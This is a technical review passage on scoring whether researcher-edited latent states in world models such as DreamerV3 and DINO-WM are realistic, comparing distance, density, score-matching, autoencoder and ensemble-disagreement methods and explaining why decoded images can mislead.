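Each discrete choice in DreamerV3's code z is usually represented as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the selected option and a 0 for each of the others. A code of 32 choices with 32 options each therefore has 1,024 entries.

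The entries for a choice always add up to 1, so the last one is redundant. Because their sum has no variance, the covariance matrix is singular, meaning it has no inverse. Dropping one entry per choice removes this redundancy. A pseudo-inverse also gives an answer, but it ignores changes in the sum, so adding 5 to every entry of a choice would leave the score unchanged even though the result isn't a legal code. It is best to check that the code is legal before computing any distance.

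Mahalanobis distance also penalizes rare options heavily. When a variable records a single choice among several options, an option that occurs with frequency π has a squared distance of 1/π − 1. This is 1 for an option that occurs half the time and 99 for one that occurs 1% of the time, so a few rare but natural options can dominate the total. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* avoids the problem by leaving its 0/1 variables out of the distance, but the omitted variables then need a separate check.

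An RSSM already contains a density model, its dynamics predictor. The score −log p(z | h) is the sum of the negative log-probabilities that this predictor gives to the options selected in the code z. A high score means that the code is improbable given the memory h. With natural logarithms, an option with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the score and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The score directly tests for the mismatch that arises when a researcher replaces z but keeps h.

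The score has several limits:

- Its normal level depends on the situation. Codes are harder to predict when an enemy might appear than in an empty corridor. Subtracting the score that the predictor expects on average for that memory, which is the entropy of its distribution, corrects for some of this.
- Very low scores are suspicious here too. Suppose each of 32 choices has two options with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Sampled codes score 21.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1. An edit that picks the likelier option every time scores 16.3, well below the normal range.
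- The predictor treats the choices as independent once h is known. If a door will be either open or closed with equal probability, and all 32 choices depend on which, then a code that is half "open" and half "closed" gets the same score as either real one.
- DreamerV3's 1% uniform mixture means that, with 32 options, no choice can add more than about 8.1. One nearly impossible choice can disappear in a sum of 32 terms. The largest single term should have its own threshold.
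- The score takes h for granted. If the researcher has edited h, the predictor may produce a confident but meaningless distribution.

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, tested a similar score in DreamerV2. They wanted to detect changes in the environment, so they had a real observation at each step. Their score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the posterior and prior distributions of z, which measures how much the observation changed the model's prediction. A researcher who edits the logits of z has a full edited distribution and can compute the same divergence between it and the prior.

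The AUROC depended heavily on what had changed. It was at least 0.99 when cars became invisible in the Atari game Freeway, but about 0.51, barely better than guessing, when the damping changed for a simulated four-legged robot.

Zollicoffer and colleagues also found that the score can flag situations that were always possible. In a small grid world, their agent had learned to walk from left to right through a door and almost never saw the back of the door. When it later started on the right, the score flagged the back of the door as new. Training the agent from both sides raised detection accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91. A high −log p(z | h) may therefore mean only that the agent rarely explored that situation.

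### Learned density models

A density model gives high scores to states like those in the reference set, without assuming that those states follow a single Gaussian. A simple version is kernel density estimation, which centres a small bump on every reference state and adds them up.

Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a game in which an agent lands a spacecraft. They injected nine kinds of fault, such as sensor noise and a stuck engine. Averaged over the faults, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.649, and kernel density estimation had 0.730. LunarLander states have only eight dimensions, and kernel density estimation gets worse with more dimensions, so the ranking may not hold for latent states.

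One of their faults, which replaces the agent's observations with real ones from a few steps earlier, closely resembles copying a natural state from another moment. The best of the eight detectors, which examined transitions rather than single states, had an AUROC of only 0.697 on this fault. A density score for the state alone carries little information about this fault, because every delayed observation is natural.

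Neural networks can model densities in far more dimensions, but their early record at flagging unfamiliar inputs was poor. Glow, a density model trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher density to pictures of house numbers than to its own training images, yet its samples never looked like house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that the house numbers were like the mean of a Gaussian, which has high density but lies outside the typical set.

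Their test compares an input's negative log-probability with the average over the training data and flags large differences in either direction. Averaging over a batch of inputs makes the test more sensitive. With the CIFAR-10 model, it flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, but only 1% of ordinary batches. It failed completely for Glow trained on photographs of celebrities, because the probabilities of CIFAR images overlapped almost perfectly with those of the celebrity photographs.

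This test is weak for a single edit, which gives a batch of one. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) adapts it to single inputs by using the fraction of training examples with scores at least as extreme as a p-value. Held-out episodes would be a better source for that fraction. If the researcher applies the same editing method in many independent episodes, the edited states can form a batch. A rejection then shows that the method shifts the distribution, but not which edits caused the shift.

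Later work examined whether the failure was due more to using pixels than to using density. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes that density estimation works better on a network's internal representations, and tests this by training a diffusion model on them. It also proves that density alone gives the best possible AUROC if unfamiliar inputs are spread uniformly. Edited states don't meet that condition, and those made by averaging often lie where the density is highest.

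Yu and colleagues used flow matching to learn another kind of score for RSSM states. A network learns to move natural next states, step by step, until they follow a standard Gaussian. A new state's score is based on how far from the origin it ends up. This score isn't an exact probability because it leaves out how much the network stretches or compresses space along the way.

The nearest-neighbour and flow-matching scores were each tested as a filter that blocked a random controller's actions when the predicted transition looked unfamiliar. In the simulated obstacle task, 60% of 200 runs stayed safe with the nearest-neighbour filter and 91% with the flow-matching filter. On a real robot, 24% of 50 runs stayed safe with the nearest-neighbour filter and 90% with the flow-matching filter. The flow-matching filter still accepted some dangerous actions as familiar when the dynamics model underestimated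 their effects.

### Denoising score matching and MEND

Many modern density models learn the direction in which density increases instead of the density itself, using a method called denoising score matching. The "score" here is the gradient of the log-density, which points towards more probable states.

Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, use it to find prediction errors in DINO-WM, the world model whose latent state consists of one feature vector per image patch. Their network judges a next state given the current one, so it partly tests whether the state follows from the past. It learns as follows:

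1. Take a current state c and the real next state y from a recorded episode.
2. Pick a noise scale σ, draw Gaussian noise ε, and form the corrupted state y + σε.
3. Give the network the corrupted state, c and σ, and train it to output −ε/σ. This arrow points from the corrupted state back towards y.
4. Repeat over many transitions. Several real states could have produced the same corrupted one, so the network learns the average arrow. That average equals the gradient of the log-density of noisy next states.

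To judge a predicted or edited state, the researcher puts it in place of the corrupted state and measures the squared length of the output vector. If only one next state is possible and the edited state is a distance r from it, the output vector has length r/σ². A long vector therefore means the state is far from where it should be. Alrasheed and colleagues use σ = 0.39 for detection and standardise the result against predictions they know to be correct.

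The tests of MEND used two navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze. For each task, DINO-WM's predictions were split at the median error, and the half with larger errors was labeled incorrect. The baseline was a diagonal Gaussian, which gives every entry its own variance but ignores correlations between entries.

| Task | AUROC, MEND | AUROC, diagonal Gaussian | Localisation, MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
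| Wall | 0.801 | 0.648 | 0.712 |
| PointMaze | 0.691 | 0.631 | 0.874 |

The localisation column gives the area under the precision–recall curve for using the arrow's length at each patch to identify patches with large errors. Guessing scores 0.5. Localisation was better in PointMaze than in Wall, although detection was worse, so a score that is poor at detecting whether a whole state is wrong can still help locate the errors within it. For an edit meant to move one block, a map of these lengths could show whether the strange patches are around the block or somewhere unrelated.

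The diagonal Gaussian is a weak baseline because it can't detect a mismatch between position and velocity. In the invented example, it would give edit B a score of 2, the same as the unedited state. These results don't show that MEND outperforms a well-estimated Mahalanobis distance, or one that also takes the current state into account.

Adding the action to MEND's input didn't help, and gave an AUROC of 0.799 on Wall. Without the action, MEND can test only whether some action could have led to the next state. Alrasheed and colleagues point out that an error can also move a prediction within the set of reachable states, to a valid but different future. No score of this kind can detect such an error. They also use the arrow to correct predictions, but this corrects only the part of an error that leaves the set.

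The gradient's length can be zero at an unlikely state as well as at a likely one. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be −1 or +1. At the midpoint, the pulls toward the two values cancel and the gradient is zero, although with σ = 0.39 the density there is only about 7% of its peak. An edit that averages two possible futures could land on such a point. To check for this, the researcher can nudge the state slightly and compute the gradient again. The new gradient points back toward the original state if that state was at a peak, and away from it if it was in a valley between peaks.

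MEND's results come from the model's own prediction errors, which may look quite different from researchers' edits. Adding random noise to states would be a poor way to test how MEND handles such edits. Alrasheed and colleagues avoid it for their main results because the network is trained to recognise that kind of corruption.

### A VAE as a novelty detector

*Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) scores DINO-WM's latent states with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses its input into a small random code and reconstructs the input from it. The VAE reconstructs latent states, not images, and learns only from states encoded from the world model's training images. The score is the mean squared difference between a state and its reconstruction, on the assumption that the VAE will reconstruct unfamiliar states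 badly.

They add this score, multiplied by a weight, to the planner's cost for every predicted state, so the planner avoids action sequences that lead the model into unfamiliar states. They tested it on three simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves small particles, a rope or a cloth, and deliberately used little training data. The table gives the Chamfer distance, averaged over five scenes, which measures how far the points in the final arrangement are from those in the goal, so lower is better.

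| Task | Weight 0 (ordinary DINO-WM) | Weight 0.125 | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.375 | Weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

With the best weight for each task, the distance fell by 7% for particles, 27% for rope and 42% for cloth. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the weights were chosen after seeing the results, although a fixed weight of 0.25 also improved all three tasks. Five scenes is a small sample, and the cloth results fluctuate as the weight changes. Jing and Boularias measured planning performance, not how often the VAE recognised an unfamiliar state, so its accuracy as a check on edits is unknown.

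A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a state is realistic. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that autoencoders can reconstruct obvious anomalies well, including inputs far outside the range of the training data. In the invented example, a linear autoencoder with a one-number code learns the same direction as PCA, so its reconstruction error is the PCA residual. It would reconstruct edit C almost perfectly and the state (100, 100) with no error at all. A nonlinear VAE needn't behave this way. A researcher can test this by moving natural states farther and farther from the mean and checking that the reconstruction error rises.

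## Scoring the state by disagreement between dynamics models

Ensemble disagreement measures how well the training data determine what happens next, whereas distance and density scores measure whether a state resembles natural ones. A researcher trains several dynamics models, gives each of them the edited state, and compares their predictions of the next state. If the predictions differ widely, the data probably contained few similar states, and the world model's own prediction may be unreliable.

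Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) give the intuition behind this in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*. Networks that start from different weights and see the data in a different order make different predictions for inputs they haven't seen. The predictions converge once those inputs are added to the training data.

### How to compute the score

1. Encode recorded episodes with the world model and collect transitions. Each transition consists of a latent state, an action and the next latent state.
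2. Train K predictors, called the members of the ensemble, to output the next latent state. Give each member different starting weights and, usually, its own bootstrap sample, which means N transitions drawn with replacement from the N available.
3. Give every member the same edited state and the same action.
4. Measure the spread of their predictions.
5. Compare the spread with a conformal threshold computed from natural states.

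A large bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the transitions and repeats some of the others. With video data, a left-out frame usually has a near copy in the sample, so drawing whole episodes instead of single transitions makes the ensemble members' data differ more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) found five members sufficient for all its experiments.

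The simplest measure of spread is the variance of the predictions:

D(s, a) = [1/(K − 1)] × Σₖ (μₖ(s, a) − μ̄(s, a))²

Here s is the latent state, a is the action, μₖ is the prediction of member k, and μ̄ is the average of all K predictions. Since a latent state has many entries, the researcher computes this for each entry and averages the results.

The score depends on the action as well as the state, so an ordinary state with a strange action can produce a high score. If the edit changes the policy's action, it is therefore worth computing the score with both the original action and the new one.

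### What it detects in the invented example

The latent state from earlier has position p and velocity v. Suppose three members predict the next velocity as v, 0.3p + 0.7v and −0.3p + 1.3v.

| State | (p, v) | Three predictions | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Edit A | (2, 2) | 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| Edit B | (1, −1) | −1, −0.4, −1.6 | 0.49 |
| Edit C | (4, 3.6) | 3.6, 3.72, 3.48 | 0.10 |

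(These standard deviations divide by K. Dividing by K − 1, as in the formula above, gives 0.60 and 0.12, and doesn't change the order.)

In each member, the weights on p and v add up to 1. Position and velocity were nearly equal in most of the training data, and when they are equal, only the sum of the weights affects the prediction. The data therefore determined the sum but not how it is divided between p and v. The members divide it differently, so they disagree on edit B, where the two values are far apart. In edit C the values are close together, so the extreme position has almost no effect on the score.

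Edit C's score of 0.10 isn't unusual. Natural states in this example have a typical disagreement of about 0.11, and if they are Gaussian, more than a third would score higher than C. The state (100, 100) and the mean of the reference set would both score exactly 0. A one-sided distance test also misses the mean.

These blind spots are affected by how the members came to differ. Suppose they differ only in their starting weights and learn by gradient descent. The natural variance is 1.9 along the direction where p and v rise together and 0.1 along the direction where they separate. Training therefore corrects errors in the sum of the weights 19 times faster than errors in their difference. When the error in the sum has fallen to a thousandth of its starting value, about 70% of the starting error in the difference remains. If training stops there, the members look like the three above.

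If linear members instead train on bootstrap samples of noisy data until they fit their samples as well as possible, the variance of their predictions is roughly proportional to the squared Mahalanobis distance. Edit C, with a squared distance of 16, would then score nearly as high as edit B, with 20. Neural networks follow neither rule exactly, but the example is a good reason to resample the data as well as the starting weights, and to keep a separate distance score for extreme states.

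### Separating ignorance from noise

The models can make different predictions because data were scarce (epistemic uncertainty) or because the environment is random (aleatoric uncertainty). Only epistemic uncertainty is a sign of an unfamiliar state, since a natural state can also be hard to predict if it comes just before a random event such as a coin toss.

To separate the two, each member can predict a probability distribution over next states instead of a single value. The Jensen–Shannon divergence then compares two quantities:

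JS = H(average of the K distributions) − average of the K values of H

H is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the total uncertainty and the second is the average noise the members predict, so the difference is the uncertainty due to their disagreement.

Suppose a door will be either open or closed at the next step. If two members each give both outcomes a probability of 0.5, the average distribution and each member's distribution have an entropy of 0.69. The divergence is 0 because the members' distributions are identical, even though both are uncertain. If one member gives "open" a probability of 1 and the other gives "closed" a probability of 1, the average distribution still has an entropy of 0.69, but each member's distribution has an entropy of 0, so the divergence is 0.69.

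*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) interprets this quantity as the expected information gained about the model's parameters from learning the true outcome. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) describes a related calculation, which takes the KL divergence of each member's distribution from the average distribution. The mean of those divergences equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

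For Gaussian predictions, the entropy of the average distribution has no exact formula. Seo and colleagues therefore use the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which replaces H with a different entropy, −log ∫ p(z)² dz, that does have one. When all members predict the same noise variance σ² for a single number, their score simplifies to:

JR = −log[ (1/K²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(−(μᵢ − μⱼ)² / 4σ²) ]

Each term in the sum measures how much two members' predictions overlap. If each member in the invented example predicts noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, edit B scores 0.69 and edit C scores 0.05. With a standard deviation of 1, edit B's score falls to 0.11, although the three predicted means are unchanged.

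That is the right behaviour if the predicted noise is accurate, but the members may estimate the noise badly when the edited state is unfamiliar. If they all predict a lot of noise, the score can be low even for a bad edit. Computing the plain variance alongside the score is an easy way to notice this.

The Jensen–Rényi score also has a maximum of log K, or about 1.61 for five members. It reaches this maximum when no two predictions overlap, and then it can't distinguish a bad edit from a worse one. The score can easily reach the maximum when the latent state has over a thousand entries, because small differences in many entries add up.

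### From Plan2Explore to a separate ensemble

Sekar and colleagues instead used disagreement to help an agent, Plan2Explore, learn about an environment before it received any task. The agent practised inside an RSSM world model and earned an internal reward for reaching states where five small predictors disagreed. Visiting those states in the real environment produced new training data, which reduced the disagreement. Afterwards, the agent could learn tasks inside the world model without further practice in the environment, and it almost matched a Dreamer agent that had received task rewards throughout.

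The five predictors were already separate from the main world model. They took its latent state and an action and predicted the features that the encoder would extract from the next image. Each predictor output only a mean, and the reward was calculated with the variance formula above.

Other methods treat disagreement as a warning. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) mentions MOReL, which ends an imagined rollout with a penalty when the model seems to have reached states unlike its training data, and MOPO, which subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the reward. Disagreement is also treated as a warning when checking an edited state.

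Seo and colleagues' safety filter has the design that is easiest to apply to edited states. They train the world model, freeze it, and then train five small networks (ten for the simulated car) on latent transitions from the same data. Each network has five fully connected layers and outputs a mean and a variance for each entry of the next latent state. Because the world model stays frozen, a researcher can add such an ensemble to an existing model without altering the experiment.

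They give several reasons for not training several copies of the world model's dynamics instead:

- A world model learns its latent states and its dynamics together, so the copies would have to predict a target that keeps changing. This can make training unstable.
- An RSSM learns to match probability distributions, which doesn't fit the usual way of training an ensemble to predict a fixed target.
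- Earlier researchers got around this by training one randomly chosen copy at each step. Seo and colleagues found that this produced worse latent states and less reliable uncertainty.
- The variance that an RSSM predicts wasn't a reliable estimate of the environment's noise.
- World models are large. The separate ensemble needs only about 2 to 4 gigabytes of graphics memory, and computing the latent state and its uncertainty takes less than 0.1 seconds.

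They compared the designs on the simulated car, with no training data from its unsafe region. The last column gives the share of test drives that stayed safe.

| Uncertainty score | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised | Safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ensemble, Jensen–Rényi | 95.1% | 93.1% | 96.7% |
| Separate ensemble, variance of means | 97.2% | 88.8% | 93.8% |
| Ensemble inside the RSSM, variance of means | 97.6% | 84.6% | 92.5% |
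| Largest noise predicted by any member | 88.1% | 78.5% | 79.0% |

The second and third rows use the same measure of spread, so they are the fairest comparison between a separate ensemble and one inside the world model. The separate ensemble is slightly better on balance, but this is only one simple task. Stronger reasons to choose it are that it takes little compute and works with a frozen model.

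Jensen–Rényi divergence also has a small advantage over plain variance here, which Seo and colleagues attribute partly to the low noise in this task. They argue that variance mixes noise with epistemic uncertainty, but Sekar and colleagues point out that predictions of the mean converge even in a random environment, so their disagreement eventually falls to zero. Both are partly right, because noise averages out with unlimited data, but with limited data it leaves the members with slightly different means, which raises the variance in noisy situations.

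Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a separate ensemble may not reflect the world model's true uncertainty. The small networks may agree on a state where the world model predicts badly, or disagree on one where it predicts well. They also model the next state as Gaussian, which is a poor fit when several quite different outcomes are possible.

Berger and colleagues used a similar ensemble of five predictors on RSSMs trained for four control tasks. They selected the starting states with the highest and lowest disagreement and compared predicted body positions with those in the simulator. Predictions from the high-disagreement states began with larger errors and improved as the model received observations. Some of these states came from rollouts that replayed actions chosen for a different sequence of states, so the actions often didn't fit the states. Edits can create the same mismatch. These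 results support using disagreement for the first step after an edit, though it became a poor guide later in the rollout.

### A direct test with changed physics

Khan and Šiljak tested whether disagreement between predictors tracks physical error. They used DINO-WM on Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block, and trained three predictors on top of the frozen image encoder. A separate probe estimated the block's position from each predicted latent state. The physical error was the distance between this estimate and the block's true position in the simulator.

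In the one-step tests, the predictors received three real frames and predicted the next one. Under normal conditions, across 9,400 predictions from 200 rollouts, disagreement and physical error had a rank correlation of 0.56. Disagreement identified the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.80. Part of the correlation arose because fast-moving blocks are harder to predict, but a correlation of 0.41 remained after Khan and Šiljak controlled for how far the block moved. Disagreement is therefore a decent guide to which ordinary situations are hard to predict.

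They then changed the environment partway through 200 rollouts and compared each one with an identical rollout without the change. The table gives the average ratio between the two.

| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, on which the block keeps sliding | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| Friction coefficient between pusher and block raised from 0 to 2 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Sudden 80-pixel shove to the block, when it happens | 11.2 | 1.00 |
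| Different lighting, with the same physics | 1.04 | 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, the predictions became much worse while the members agreed more. An alarm set to flag 5% of normal rollouts flagged only 2% of the slippery ones. The block moved almost twice as far per step on the slippery floor, which should have raised disagreement, so its movement doesn't explain the drop. When Khan and Šiljak compared steps with similar movement, disagreement fell even more.

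The lighting change, by contrast, raised disagreement more than any of the physical changes did, even though it left the physics untouched. The ratio of 1.04 comes from the probe's error on the new images.

The shove is a less informative case. When it happens, the predictors' input frames don't show it yet, so their predictions can't change. But two steps later, the displaced block was visible in the input, and disagreement had fallen to 0.74 times its normal level.

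Another experiment is closer to how researchers edit a state. Khan and Šiljak kept the current frame and action but replaced the two earlier frames with frames from another rollout. This combines natural parts in an unnatural way, like placing a new code z beside an unrelated memory h. Disagreement rose to between 1.24 and 1.28 times its normal level.

This is evidence that disagreement rises when inputs are mismatched, as they often are after an edit. But the rise of about a quarter is an average over many cases, and it could easily be smaller than the ordinary variation between situations. The result doesn't establish that a threshold on disagreement would catch a single edit of this kind.

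### Why the members agreed when they were wrong

Khan and Šiljak tested whether the slippery floor went unnoticed because the frozen encoder discards the relevant information. A small classifier trained on the same three-frame inputs distinguished the slippery floor from the normal one with an AUROC of 0.77, so those inputs contained at least some of the information.

Next they tested whether the predictors use it by replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of how the block had been moving. A sliding block's next position depends on its speed, so this should have made the predictions on the slippery floor much worse. But the latent prediction error of the original DINO-WM model fell by 2.5%, and the errors of the three new predictors rose by only 2 to 3%, which showed that the predictors were not using the block's motion.

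A predictor could fit the training data well without estimating friction or the block's speed. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current frame and the action almost determine the next frame. Friction was also the same in all the training episodes.

The slippery floor differs from edit B in the invented example, where the members disagreed about the edited state because the training data had left them free to use position and velocity in different ways. On the slippery floor, the members had all learned the same rule, which no longer held. Changing the floor altered the correct answer without moving the inputs to a place where the members differed.

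Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble wouldn't solve the problem, because evidence that every member ignores can't make their predictions differ. The argument is convincing for members that all ignore the block's motion. But they didn't test members with different encoders or training histories, some of which might learn to use that motion.

The experiment with copied frames also shows that disagreement can miss unrealistic edits. The copied frames made a sliding block appear to have stood still, which is physically wrong, but disagreement rose by only about 5%. If the predictors barely use some part of the state, a researcher can edit that part heavily and still get a low disagreement score.

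*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) found a similar failure in DreamerV3. Cao and Bansal trained the model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The Jensen–Rényi score of Seo and colleagues stayed low everywhere, including inside the zone. But the distance between the predicted latent state and the one encoded from the next image rose when the car entered the zone.

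This result makes sense because the members receive only a latent state and an action. If a car inside the zone has the same latent state as it would without the zone, the members must produce the same predictions and the same disagreement for any given action, however much they are trained on the original data.

This failure is sometimes harmless. If an edit moves a block and the aim is to test whether the new state is familiar, disagreement is a reasonable score because the physics hasn't changed. Disagreement is a poor check when the edit is supposed to represent new physics, such as an icy road in a model trained only on dry ones. The members may agree on an ordinary dry-road prediction, and a researcher could mistake their agreement for evidence that the model handles ice.

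Comparing the prediction with the next real observation would show the error, as it did for Cao and Bansal. But an edited state usually has no next real observation unless the researcher can stage the situation.

### How far to trust Khan and Šiljak's results

The ensemble had only three members, each trained with about 5% of the training steps and 21% of the episodes used for the original DINO-WM predictor. Khan and Šiljak consider this the main threat to their results. Better-trained members would disagree by different amounts, so the 2% alarm rate in particular might change.

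The general pattern is probably more reliable. The ratios compare each rollout with its own unchanged version, so a uniform shift in disagreement cancels out. Using any two ensemble members led to the same conclusions as using all three, and the original model also did not account for the block's motion.

The probe also adds error, typically 4.8 pixels in the one-step tests, which is not far below the typical physical error of 7.9 pixels. To remove the probe's bias, Khan and Šiljak compared its reading of the prediction with its reading of the real next frame. The ratio for the slippery floor then rose from 2.79 to 3.04, so the probe wasn't creating the effect.

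The experiments cover one world model, one task and one deterministic simulator. DINO-WM uses a frozen encoder and receives the pusher's velocity directly, so its predictions may depend unusually little on motion in the images. An RSSM learns its own latent states and has memory, so it might behave differently, although Cao and Bansal's result suggests that it can also miss changed physics.

### Vakalis's audit of several world models

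Vakalis tested how well disagreement ranks prediction errors, mostly on a simulated running robot called Cheetah. One of the model families was PreJEPA, which resembles DINO-WM because its five predictors share a frozen DINOv2 encoder. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the error in the predicted features when the test situations came from the trained policy, but only 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, when they came from random actions.

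To find the cause of the drop, Vakalis separately varied how far the starting situations and the subsequent actions were from the trained policy's usual ones. Disagreement became a worse guide to error as either distance increased. This is a concern for edited states, which are often far from the usual situations by design.

This is consistent with the finding that disagreement responds to unfamiliar inputs. An ensemble could give high scores to all unfamiliar states without giving the highest scores to those with the largest errors. The scores could then be used to detect strange edits, but not to decide which of two strange edits leads to the better prediction.

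Vakalis also compared disagreement with a score, derived from Mahalanobis distance, that measures how far a state is from familiar ones. A third score weighted the two equally. Vakalis chose this combination on PreJEPA, where it had ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone, and then applied it unchanged to two other model families.

| World model | Disagreement | Distance | Combined |
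|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, three runs | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.756 |
| LeWorldModel, three runs | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.388 |

The numbers are rank correlations with prediction error. Disagreement did best in both families, and adding distance made the ranking slightly worse. Comparing the two rows is less meaningful because the models have different latent states and each architecture had its own measure of disagreement. The wider study included DreamerV3, but Vakalis tested only what its states encode, not its disagreement.

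These results favour disagreement for anticipating prediction errors, but distance scores are still useful. In the invented example, Mahalanobis distance flags edit C and the three-member ensemble misses it. Averaging the two scores would weaken that warning, whereas keeping them separate lets a researcher see that the edited state is extreme even though the ensemble members agree about what follows.

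### Applying the score to an edit

Disagreement varies a lot between natural situations. In Push-T, it had a rank correlation of 0.57 with how far the block moved, so an edit that speeds up the block could raise the score even if the result is natural. The reference set should therefore contain states in which the block moves at the edit's intended speed.

A second comparison divides the edited state's score by the unedited state's score. This removes some of the difficulty that the two situations share, as Khan and Šiljak's paired rollouts do. It works less well for edits that are meant to change the difficulty, where a reference patch of the intended situation is a better baseline.

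In an RSSM, the researcher must also choose what the members predict. Berger and colleagues' members predict the next memory h. Because h is deterministic, noise can't explain their disagreement. The researcher can also run the world model for one step and measure how far the members' predictions are from the value it computes. If the members all make the same wrong prediction, their spread will be small but this error will be large. However, this error measures only how well the members imitate the world model on this input. The world model's own prediction could still be wrong about the environment.

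A low disagreement score is useful only if the ensemble can detect the kind of mistake the edit might contain. If the edit replaces z and keeps h, for example, the researcher can test this by pairing h from one episode with z from an unrelated one, then computing the AUROC for separating these mismatched states from natural ones using the disagreement score. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, a low score for the real edit is almost no evidence that the edited state is realistic.

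Khan and Šiljak recommend first confirming that the predictors can identify the quantity whose uncertainty they are used to estimate. For an edit to velocity, the researcher could remove or shuffle the parts of natural states that encode velocity and measure how much the ensemble members' predictions worsen. If the predictions hardly worsen, the members aren't using velocity, and their agreement can't show that the edited velocity is realistic.

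## Why a decoder can draw a plausible image from an unfamiliar state

A decoder outputs an image for any vector, and for several separate reasons that image can be convincing even if the model would never reach the state. This matters because researchers often also check an edited state by decoding it and looking at the image, since distance, density and disagreement scores are hard to picture. If they moved a ball to the right and the decoder draws a ball on the right, the edit seems to have worked, but the state may still be one the model would never reach.

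### Changes the decoder doesn't draw

The decoder and the dynamics model both take the latent state as input, but they don't have to use the same parts of it. Let dec be the decoder, f the dynamics model with the action held fixed, s a natural state and d the change a researcher makes to it. The change is invisible in the image but still alters the prediction when:

dec(s + d) = dec(s), but f(s + d) ≠ f(s)

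Edit B in the invented example is such a case. It reverses the velocity from 1 to −1 at position 1, which doesn't change the image, even though B has the largest Mahalanobis distance of the three edits. If the dynamics model adds a tenth of the velocity to the position at each step, the next position is 1.1 without the edit and 0.9 with it. After ten steps at constant velocity, the positions are 2 and 0.

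A single frame without motion blur shows where things are but not how fast they are moving, so even a perfect decoder has to draw the same picture for two states that differ only in velocity. *Learning deep dynamical models from image pixels* (2014) therefore described each image with one set of features and predicted what comes next from a larger state built from several time steps.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, produced real counterparts to edit B. In four simulated environments, they rendered pairs of situations with the same positions and opposite velocities. The first frames of each pair were identical in every pixel, and the later frames drifted apart. The argument has a different consequence for each kind of world model:

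- LeWM encodes each frame separately into one vector, so both situations in a pair get the same vector. The velocity isn't in that vector at all.
- An RSSM can store velocity in its memory h. Its two states can then differ and lead to different predictions, but an accurate decoder still draws the same frame from both.
- DINO-WM can use a short history of frames. Editing an earlier frame changes the apparent motion without changing the picture of the current one.

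The same applies to anything else outside the picture, such as a key the agent picked up in another room.

Trained networks rarely ignore a change completely, so it helps to measure how strongly the image responds to changes in different directions. *Information Is Not Implementation* (Chen and Zhou, 2026) measured this for decoders that turn the features of three image encoders back into images. The features were changed by 1% along high-variance directions, in which natural features vary a lot, and along low-variance directions, in which they hardly vary. The mean squared change in the image was 51 times as large for the low-variance directions with the DINOv2 decoder and 42 times as large with SigLIP2, but only 0.43 times as large with MAE.

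A DINOv2 decoder like this one would probably make an edit in a rare direction obvious, and might exaggerate a harmless one. The MAE decoder would partly hide such edits. Changing only the length of a feature vector affected the image 3 to 25 times less than changing its direction, so an edit that stretches a state could also be hard to see. These decoders don't belong to world models, and the ratios would differ for other decoders, but a researcher can make the same measurement on any decoder.

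For any edit, the researcher can compute how much the image changes and how much the predicted next state changes. The researcher should then divide each change by its typical size when one natural state replaces another. If an edit changes the image by a tenth of the typical amount and the next state by twice the typical amount, the image leaves out most of the edit's effect.

This comparison is especially important for edits found by gradient descent. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) describes how an optimiser can exploit a dynamics model's sensitivity to its state input, so its planner blocks gradients through that input. A search for an edit that changes the model's prediction could exploit the same sensitivity, and the decoded image might hardly change.

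### Familiar pictures from unfamiliar codes

A decoder learns to turn the codes of training images back into those images. For other codes, the output depends on how the network generalises, and it often consists of walls, floors and objects from the training data.

Suppose a code of −1 stands for one maze and +1 for another. Given a code of 0.3, a decoder whose output changes gradually would draw a blend of the two, and a researcher would notice the half-transparent walls. A decoder that switches sharply at 0 would draw a crisp picture of the second maze, so the researcher would see nothing wrong.

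In extreme cases, an autoencoder with far more parameters than it needs can turn an unfamiliar input into a training image. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (2018) describes networks that did this directly with arbitrary input images. *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (2019) repeatedly fed a network's output back into it, starting from 40,000 unfamiliar photographs and 20,000 images of random noise. For one network, every stable end point found this way was a training image, but some other networks also had stable end points that were not training images. World-model decoders usually learn from much more data, so their tendency to reproduce individual training images is probably weaker.

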